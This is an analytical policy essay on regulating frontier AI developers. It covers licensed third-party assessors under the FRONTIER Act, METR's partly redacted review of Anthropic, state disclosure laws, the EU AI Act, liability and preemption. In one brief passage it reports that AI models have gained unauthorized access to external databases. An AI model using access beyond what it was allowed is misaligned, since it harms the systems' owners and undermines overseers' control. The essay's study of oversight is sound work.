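Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four assurance levels. At level 1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly assesses a particular system. At level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor gets more access to private information and looks more broadly at the organization. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Only at level 4 could an auditor rule out that the company was deceiving it about something important, so for now even a good audit depends partly on the company's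 honesty.

Some of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and other organizations that already evaluate models, so they could gain from a rule requiring developers to hire evaluators. They also know better than most how little access evaluators usually get.

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would give the licensing power to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, its process for keeping them up to date, how it would recommend fixes, and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate. As in Hadfield and Clark's model, private assessors would devise the methods and the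 government would approve them.

Developers above certain levels of revenue and AI spending would have to retain a licensed assessor and give it timely access to staff, systems, unredacted records and anything else it reasonably needed. A developer could impose only narrow security and confidentiality rules, and the assessor would describe any serious limits on its access in its report.

A normal cycle would run like this:

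1. At least once every six months, the assessor sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the assessor what it has done, or will do, about the recommended fixes.
3. Within seven more days, the assessor gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary of the findings with the assessor's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

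Sending the report to both at once prevents the developer from softening it in private. If new information invalidated an earlier favorable finding, the assessor would have to report that within seven days. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours so that the Secretary could consider an emergency order.

This is continuing supervision of a few companies and does not require anyone to clear a model before release. A developer could release a new model the day after one report, and the next report might not be due for almost six months. The assessor would mainly examine the company's safety framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards. The assessment would also cover models the company used only internally, which a check at release would miss. But the Act sets no specific penalty for rejecting a recommended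 fix, and it leaves the Under Secretary to write rules on when a fix is mandatory.

### The standard that assessors would apply

The assessor would judge whether the developer's precautions were good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Let B be the anticipated benefits, p the probability of a catastrophe and H the harm that it would do. A model meets the standard, roughly, if

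B > p × H

This test is unusual for a safety regulator, and it can be lenient. Suppose a model has anticipated benefits of $20 billion and a 1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. Now suppose an extra safeguard costing $100 million would cut the chance to 0.1%. The safeguard would reduce the expected harm by $9 billion, far more than it costs, but the developer would meet the standard without it. A better test would also depend on whether any further precaution was worth its cost.

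Estimating the benefits is also a problem. An assessor with expertise in pathogens or computer security has no special ability to forecast a model's economic value, and the most readily available forecast will usually be the developer's own. The test does, however, account for the benefits lost when a useful model is kept off the market, and assessors can apply it without an agreed maximum acceptable risk.

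### Keeping the assessors honest

The Act mostly handles conflicts of interest by requiring the Under Secretary to write rules. These rules would have to make assessors disclose their funding and audit their own staff and leaders for ties to the industry. The person leading each assessment would certify that the assessor had no conflicts. The developer would still choose the assessor, though, and presumably pay it.

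The Act is stricter about conflicts of interest in a separate yearly audit, which would check whether a wider group of developers were following their own safety frameworks. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The July text does not extend either ban to the licensed assessors, whose work is more important, although the Under Secretary's rules might.

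An assessor could lose its licence for misleading the government about its methods, departing from them in an important way, or losing its independence. It could also lose its licence if technology made its methods obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard. In the last case, it would keep its licence only if it had reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer then failed to make. This gives an assessor a strong reason to write down its doubts, even when doing so might displease a customer.

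Victims of a catastrophe could almost never sue the assessor, because they would need clear and convincing evidence that its willful misconduct had caused death or serious physical injury. Without some protection, a nonprofit with 30 employees might refuse to examine a model that could do billions of dollars in damage. But protection this strong would leave the threat of losing the licence as nearly the only deterrent to careless assessment.

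The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would report every year on how many assessors there were, whether they could meet demand, and how independent they were of the industry.

### Evidence from other industries

The best evidence on paid auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required many factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year randomized trial of an alternative, run with the state's pollution regulator and covering 473 factories.

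About half the factories kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. The engineers' measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. In response, the factories cut pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest people.

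The trial introduced several changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Pollution readings are also fairly easy for a second engineer to repeat, whereas two competent assessors might honestly disagree about a model's risk.

Credit ratings are closer to AI assessment in that respect, because they are expert judgments about unlikely events. Investors used to pay for them. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings. After S&P switched, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's, and the increase came on bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit. This was not a randomized experiment, but comparing ratings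 of the same bonds makes it hard to find another explanation.

The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. This figure is limited evidence about who should pay assessors, since poor models and a collapse in house prices also contributed to the downgrades.

The Boeing 737 MAX is an extreme case because Boeing employees did some of the FAA's checking. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the aircraft cited an internal survey conducted in 2016, during certification. Among the employees in these roles who responded, 39% perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the flight-control software involved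 in both crashes. An outside assessor would face less pressure from managers, but it could be misled just as badly if it saw only what the company chose to show it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined Anthropic in 2026 without payment. The examination shows how much control a company can keep even when it does not pay the examiner.

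METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Faster research could produce dangerous abilities before anyone had prepared safeguards for them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the project for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. They also saw benchmark scores for internal models, data on training and computing power, and forecasts for a future model, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

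METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. Anthropic's version of a broad capability index showed a speed-up of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from all developers lowered that estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, but was very unsure of that number.

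Readers cannot check most of the key evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. Halfway through the assessment, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

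METR criticized Anthropic all the same. In its public risk report in August, the company had put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the company was less certain in the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged that the company's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject, partly because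 it relied on a weak staff survey.

An outside examiner that depended on Anthropic's goodwill still contradicted the company in public several times. This is encouraging, but Anthropic had invited the scrutiny, and a company with more to hide might not invite it.

METR's terms also varied between jobs. For an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic and had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it made no redactions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, by contrast, Anthropic, Google, Meta and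 OpenAI all gave access to internal models, and redactions had little effect on the main conclusions.

A committee of Britain's House of Commons took notice of the November redactions. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for Anthropic on December 4 that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not supply the missing material. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the full report.

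The FRONTIER Act would solve part of this problem. The assessor would send its report straight to the Under Secretary, and officials could check its reasoning against the unredacted supporting evidence. They could also review any redaction in the public version that looked too broad. But protecting trade secrets would still be a valid reason to redact, and freedom of information law would not apply to the reports, so the public might see no more than it did in November.

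### Ways to make assessors more independent

Assigning assessors to developers at random is the remedy with the best evidence. Assessors would have less reason to please a developer if the developer did not decide whether they got their next contract. But random assignment conflicts with the theory of regulatory markets, in which private regulators invest in better methods because developers can choose among them. Under random assignment, an assessor with better methods would not get more work. As a compromise, the government could assign the work and give more of it to assessors whose findings were confirmed when checked.

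Assigning assessors to developers would also be difficult in practice. With perhaps five developers and three qualified assessors, they would all soon know one another, and each new assignment would reveal a company's secrets to another organization. Getting such a system adopted may be even harder. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to certain securities, but the final law ordered a study instead, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted the Senate's plan.

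Pooled funding is less disruptive. Developers would pay into a common fund, and a regulator or another independent body would pay the assessors from it. The sums would be small for these companies. The UK's AI Security Institute has a budget of about £66 million a year, and if five developers split that equally, each would pay around £13 million. The FRONTIER Act already lets the Under Secretary collect fees to cover the cost of registering developers, and Congress could extend those fees to cover assessments. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having insurers pay, since an insurer loses money when an assessor underestimates a risk. They think there is too little evidence to recommend any one funding model.

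Another body could also check the assessors' work. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The repeated measurements in Gujarat served a similar purpose. The FRONTIER Act goes partway by letting the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce an earlier finding. These repeat assessments would be more useful if they were routine and unannounced than if they were ordered only after something had gone wrong.

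Having government employees do the assessments is the most direct way to remove the commercial conflict, and they could also see classified information about threats. But they would answer to politicians who may want a particular company to succeed or fail, and their agency would have to recruit from the same small group of experts. A government could run the tests that need classified knowledge itself and leave the rest to private assessors.

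None of these remedies fully solves the problem of access. METR took no money from Anthropic, but the company could still redact its findings. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to embed evaluators from several organizations and show them about as much as the company's internal risk teams see. Involving several organizations would make it harder to mislead or punish any one of them. But Anthropic could end a voluntary arrangement at any time, whereas a legal right of access would continue through a disagreement with the company.

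### The supply of qualified assessors

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people outside the companies worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. The UK's institute had more than 100 technical staff, and its American counterpart had far fewer resources.

That may be enough to start with, if the law covers only a few companies. METR's November assessment took about 2.5 × 11 = 27.5 person-weeks and dealt with one kind of risk at one developer. Suppose that each assessment covered four kinds of risk with the same effort, for five developers, twice a year:

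27.5 × 4 × 5 × 2 = 1,100 person-weeks

At 46 working weeks a year, that is about 24 people. A full assessment would also have to cover security and governance and follow up on fixes, so the real number could easily be several times higher. A growing profession could still supply that many. Brundage and colleagues think broad coverage is probably achievable at their lower assurance levels, but not at the highest ones.

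Keeping assessors independent may be harder than finding them. Anthropic offered a job to a member of METR's team, who declined it, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Developers can usually pay more than nonprofits, and an assessor who hopes to work for one later has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between assessors and developers, in both directions, which would help with the conflict but make recruitment harder.

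AI could help a small staff do more work. METR, for example, used free access to Anthropic's models for much of its data analysis. This saves money, but an assessor that relied heavily on a developer's model would be trusting the system it was supposed to examine.

Legislators have dealt with the shortage in different ways. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to get independent evaluations, to the extent that they can find qualified assessors. A draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress would let evaluators work without a licence. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to retain an assessor only after the Under Secretary had licensed one with room for a new client, and would then give them up to a year to comply. If the Act were reintroduced with the same deadlines and became law in January 2027, and the first licence were issued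 at the end of that year, the first report might not arrive until the middle of 2029. If no applicant met the standard for a licence, the requirement would never take effect.

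## The case for disclosure, duties of care and liability

A government can regulate developers without waiting for licensed assessors. It can require them to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and penalize them for breaking their own rules. It can also impose a duty of care, which legally requires them to take reasonable precautions, and let people who are harmed sue for compensation. Under all of these rules, the developer decides when to release a model and is held accountable for that decision afterwards.

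Supporters of this approach start from the premise that officials know little about which precautions work. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that acting early may lock in bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. They defend California's policy of letting companies design their own safeguards, making them disclose the evidence, and giving the government ways to check it. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. One of Singer's co-authors has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the California office that receives incident reports.

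### Disclosure laws in three states

SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but SB 53 has no such ban. Legislators also dropped a plan to let the attorney general rewrite the law's definitions (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*, 2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that several other state bills had likewise moved towards transparency and away from liability.

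The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 had a similar ban on unreasonable risk, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The 2026 amendments replaced much of the text with provisions modeled on California's and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

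Illinois enacted SB 315 in early July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. New York and Illinois use the same compute and revenue thresholds as California.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 |
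| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, lists ten subjects that a safety framework must cover, including how the developer decides whether a capability could be catastrophic, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it secures unreleased weights. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith.

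These duties make developers' voluntary promises enforceable. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But SB 53 does not say how safe a model must be. Because a developer risks a penalty if it falls short of its own framework, it has a reason to promise little and keep the wording vague.

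The penalties are also small. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. Developers below the $500 million revenue threshold must still publish basic facts about each new frontier model and report incidents, but the civil penalties apply only to large developers.

California's duty to report incidents has a wide gap. Singer and colleagues mention that models have already gained unauthorized access to external databases. Such a break-in would usually fall outside the state's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. California could therefore miss the smaller failures that would be most useful for identifying where a large one might come from. Singer and colleagues accept that the state must do more to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

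Employees are another source of information. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing staff who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers only employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Illinois adds an audit to check whether developers are telling the truth. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded final passage, allows the auditor to see unredacted materials and requires the auditor to describe any material failure to comply. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee may not depend on the result. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026)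 describes this as part of a shift from disclosure towards independent verification.

The audit covers compliance with the law, including the developer's own framework, but not the quality of that framework. The engrossed text also entitles the state only to a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Officials could learn that a company had broken its rules without seeing the evidence needed to judge how serious the breach was.

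It is too early to say whether disclosure has made models safer. California's first public summary of reported incidents is due on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's two years later.

### Europe's stronger version

The EU AI Act combines self-assessment with much larger penalties and a regulator that can intervene. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities match those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm in the EU. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

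For a developer that follows the EU's Code of Practice, the process is roughly this:

1. It notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it.
2. It writes a safety framework that sets out which risks it will accept and how it will measure them.
3. It tests the model, including by attacking its safeguards, reduces the risks it finds, and secures the weights.
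4. It sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, normally before release.
5. It keeps monitoring the model after release and reports serious incidents.

The developer does not have to wait for the AI Office to approve the report. The Code, published in July 2025, requires attention to four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show the Commission how it does so by other means.

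The GW Regulatory Studies Center says the EU generally relies on a manufacturer's own declaration of conformity, while the Great American AI Act makes outside assessment compulsory. It also notes that general-purpose models have separate European rules. For those models, the Code calls for outside evaluators in many cases, but the developer still sets the level of risk it will accept. The Code is stricter than California on incidents, because a signatory must report the theft of a model's weights within five days, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

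The AI Office can check a developer's claims by demanding documents and evaluating a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can then require fixes and, where needed, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum is €1.5 billion, which is enough to affect a board's decisions, unlike California's $1 million maximum.

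The 2026 amendments to the Act, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main requirements for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring software, from August 2026 to December 2027 or later. The duties for models with systemic risk stayed in place. They have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission has been able to enforce those duties only since August 2, 2026. Four months is too short to build much of an enforcement record, and fines usually take far longer. Under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. Europe's experience so far suggests that most leading developers will accept such duties, but there is little evidence of what happens when one breaks the rules.

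### Regulating the company instead of the model

The American and European laws all start with how much computing power went into a particular model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, argued that regulation should instead start with the company. They would regulate companies that spend very large sums on AI research and development, with $1 billion a year as an illustrative threshold.

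Supporters of regulating developers rather than individual models give two main reasons. First, training compute is becoming a worse guide to capability, partly because a model can perform better by doing more computation when it answers a question. Second, many of the risks come from how a company behaves rather than from the properties of any one model. A developer may fail to stop an employee stealing its research secrets, or carelessly use an unreleased model to automate its own work. A product may also combine several models, none of which looks especially dangerous alone.

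Financial regulation offers a precedent, since supervisors assess a large bank's capital, management and controls as a whole and do not approve each loan. An AI regulator could similarly examine security and internal testing across a company without deciding whether every update counts as a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument does not settle how strict the rules should be, because a legislature could use a spending threshold to trigger either simple disclosure or close supervision.

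The state laws already combine a compute threshold for the model with a revenue threshold for the company, but revenue is a poor choice. A start-up with no wealthy parent company and nothing to sell could spend $2 billion on research and be building one of the most capable models in the world. It would escape the heavier duties in all three states, whereas a spending threshold would cover it.

A spending threshold would miss a small company that copied a frontier model's abilities cheaply, or a group that took published weights and removed the safeguards. Regulating large companies makes most sense if dangerous capabilities appear in their models first and spread later, because the government would then have time to learn what smaller developers may soon be able to do. Officials would have to learn quickly if the delay is only a few months.

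### A duty of care

Disclosure laws punish a developer for breaking its own rules, while a duty of care can also punish it for having bad ones. US courts already apply such a duty in negligence cases. One well-known test, from a 1947 case about a barge, asks whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. If a precaution costs C and reduces the probability of harm H from p₁ to p₂, leaving it out is negligent when

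C < (p₁ − p₂) × H

This is stricter than the FRONTIER Act's standard, under which a model can pass because of its total benefits even if the developer left out a cheap and effective safeguard.

The Senate talks between Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar centered on a duty of this kind. Rozen (2026) reported on September 11, in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, that the bill would make companies responsible for designing safe products. Three days later, Rozen (2026) added in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the Commerce Secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. Companies could challenge in federal court a decision to block a model.

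The whole proposal depends on the word "reasonable", which nobody had publicly defined. This vagueness allows the standard to rise as safety methods improve, without new legislation, but it also leaves developers unsure of their obligations until an official or a judge decides, perhaps years later. If every company takes the same inadequate precautions, a court may be tempted to treat the common practice as reasonable, although US negligence law does not require it to.

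Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test their models, and Stan said the main disagreement was over who would run the tests. Cruz had canceled a committee session on the bill before the August recess. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill by September 29. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. Trump had said that existing powers were adequate, and Rozen took this as a sign that Trump might not sign a bill with new rules for AI.

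### Suing developers

If only officials can enforce a duty of care, its enforcement depends on their willingness to act. Private lawsuits let victims seek damages without waiting for officials. On October 7, 2026, a House Democrat released a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. SB 53 and SB 315, by contrast, leave civil penalties for violations to the attorney general, though both still allow ordinary negligence suits.

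Such suits may already be a real threat. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a report by Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey for the research organization RAND, concluded that developers face a considerable risk of liability under existing law, especially if they do not follow the industry's leading safety practices. But the law is unsettled, and a victim might have to prove which model a criminal used, that a better safeguard would have stopped the attack, and that the criminal's own choice does not relieve the developer of responsibility.

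Disclosure can make those suits easier to bring. If a company promises a safeguard in its framework and then leaves it out, the plaintiff can cite that written standard. But companies may also become reluctant to write down their worries, because an internal memo about a risk would be strong evidence against them.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive also makes claims easier. It treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Victims must show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. The Directive covers only individuals' injuries, damaged property and lost data, so a business harmed by a cyberattack would need another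 legal basis for its claim.

The economist Steven Shavell explained when liability works better than regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability has the advantage when companies know more about the risks than regulators do, because it leaves the choice of precautions to them. Regulation has the advantage when a company could not pay for the harm or might never be sued. Frontier AI developers know the most about their models, which favors liability, but a catastrophe could cost many times what any of them owns, which favors regulation.

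To see the effect of limited assets, suppose that a safeguard costs $2 billion and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%. It prevents an expected $9 billion in harm, so leaving it out is negligent. But a company worth $100 billion cannot lose more than that in court. The safeguard reduces its expected payments by only

(0.01 − 0.001) × $100 billion = $900 million

The company is better off financially without the safeguard, even if a court would certainly find it negligent after a catastrophe. A stricter liability rule would not change that.

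Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a model causes a smaller accident that could have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the company risked and could never have paid for. Let p be the chance of the catastrophe, q the chance of the smaller accident, H the catastrophic harm and A the company's assets. The extra damages D should be about

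D = (p ÷ q) × (H − A)

With p at 0.1%, q at 10%, H at $1 trillion and A at $100 billion, D is $9 billion. The company could pay that, and the threat of having to would give it a reason to prevent the catastrophe as well as the accident.

Weil's proposal works only if smaller accidents come first and have the same causes as the large one. Some risks may give no such warning. A model that could help design a pathogen might do no visible harm until someone released the pathogen. Courts would also have to estimate p and q, and experts' estimates of both differ by large factors. The US Supreme Court suggested in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the actual harm. If the smaller accident did $50 million in damage, punitive damages of $9 billion would be 180 times the harm, so Congress or the courts would probably have to change the law first.

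Weil also favors compulsory insurance. An insurer has a reason to check a developer's precautions and charge more for weak ones, but it too has limited assets. The US nuclear industry pools its risk under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each plant buys private insurance, and after a serious accident every reactor operator contributes to a common fund. Together these cover roughly $16 billion, and the Act limits operators' liability to about that amount. An AI pool of similar size would pay for a bad accident and give developers a reason to watch one another, but it would cover under 2% of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

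Liability therefore suits large harms that the developer could still afford to pay for, such as a cyberattack costing a few billion dollars. For harms that would bankrupt the developer, liability should be supplemented by rules that apply before any harm occurs, with penalties large enough to matter to the company.

### Whether federal law should displace the states

Congress can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents this. The Great American AI Act proposed a three-year ceiling. It would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use and deployment.

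DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the bill's wording could cover all three state frontier laws. According to a document from Trahan's office, reported by Roll Call, the bill would "federalize" those laws and let state attorneys general enforce the new federal standards. It would also have displaced a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI-generated content. But developers would have faced liability of up to $1 million a day for breaking the bill's safety requirements, a far heavier penalty than any of the states impose.

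The original FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft would also preempt state laws, and the administration has attacked those laws. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that some of them may face challenges under Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed in December 2025. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution.

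The case for one national rule rests partly on cost. Londono calls a patchwork of state laws "costly, confusing, and self-defeating", based on experience with other digital technologies. Another argument is that state rules can be undemocratic. A developer will not usually train one model for California and another for Ohio, so California's legislators can end up making rules for people who cannot vote for them. Catastrophic risks also cross state lines, and the federal government has the best information about many of them.

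The cost argument is weak against the laws enacted so far. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions, requirements and enforcement in the three states as nearly identical. A developer can meet both incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, and can use much the same framework in all three states. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many companies to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, which could make the state rules a national standard in practice. The worry about a patchwork would be stronger if a dozen more states passed conflicting laws.

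California and Illinois seem to accept the need for uniformity within their own borders, because both laws prevent cities and counties from making their own frontier AI rules. As a compromise with the federal government, each law also lets the state recognize a federal reporting regime at least as strict as its own, so that a developer can comply once. Illinois also requires the federal regime to include equivalent outside audits.

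Supporters of state action see the states as places to try out rules before the whole country adopts them. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* calls California the test bed for governing frontier models. Lawmakers elsewhere have learned some things from California's law. New York shortened the deadline for reporting incidents, Illinois added an audit, and federal legislators borrowed the definition of catastrophic risk. However, CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed, while those that mirrored what companies already did became law. Because no state has tried stricter rules, comparing the three similar statutes can show whether a reporting system works or an audit is affordable, but not whether stricter rules would have prevented more harm.

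Preemption also removes a safeguard against delay in Congress. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the Great American AI Act would turn the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling. If a new danger appeared during the three years of preemption, states could not regulate development in response, and Congress might do nothing. LawAI opposed the draft as written but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

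The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition to the draft from industry, civil society and labor groups. By late November, some legislators were trying a federal bill without a ceiling on state regulation. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, announced the plan that became the SAFE AI Act. Leaving out the ceiling protects states' freedom to experiment, but it gives up the concession many Republicans and AI companies wanted in return for federal rules.

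## The case against mandatory checks before release

In early May 2026, the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a government review of AI models before their release. Two free-market think tanks objected within days. Trump's June order made the review voluntary (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

Opponents of mandatory checks object most strongly to a government veto over releases. Some of their arguments also apply to compulsory testing without a veto, but are usually weaker in that case.

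### Standards that grow out of practice

In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Lyons (2026) argues that the comparison between AI models and drugs fails. A drug's chemistry does not change, so trials can estimate the probability of its dangers, whereas nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong with a language model. Developers have full access to their models and still cannot eliminate hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. Lyons concludes that government certification might reduce some risks but would give the public a false sense of security.

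Lyons would let standards develop from experience. Companies release models, some of the models cause harm, and the victims sue. Engineers learn from each case which capabilities, uses and design choices lead to injury, and turn those lessons into industry standards. Lyons admits that this is slower and messier than licensing, but thinks it adapts better and is less likely to protect incumbents.

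His main example is Mythos, a model for which Anthropic took precautions that no law required. The company discovered the model's hacking ability in its own tests and held the model back from the public. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave access to a small group of companies, including Amazon and Google, so that they could strengthen their defenses.

But Mythos also counts against Lyons's argument about uncertainty. Anthropic found the danger by testing before release, so a test can detect a particular dangerous ability even if it cannot show that a model is safe in general. A law could require less careful companies to run the same tests.

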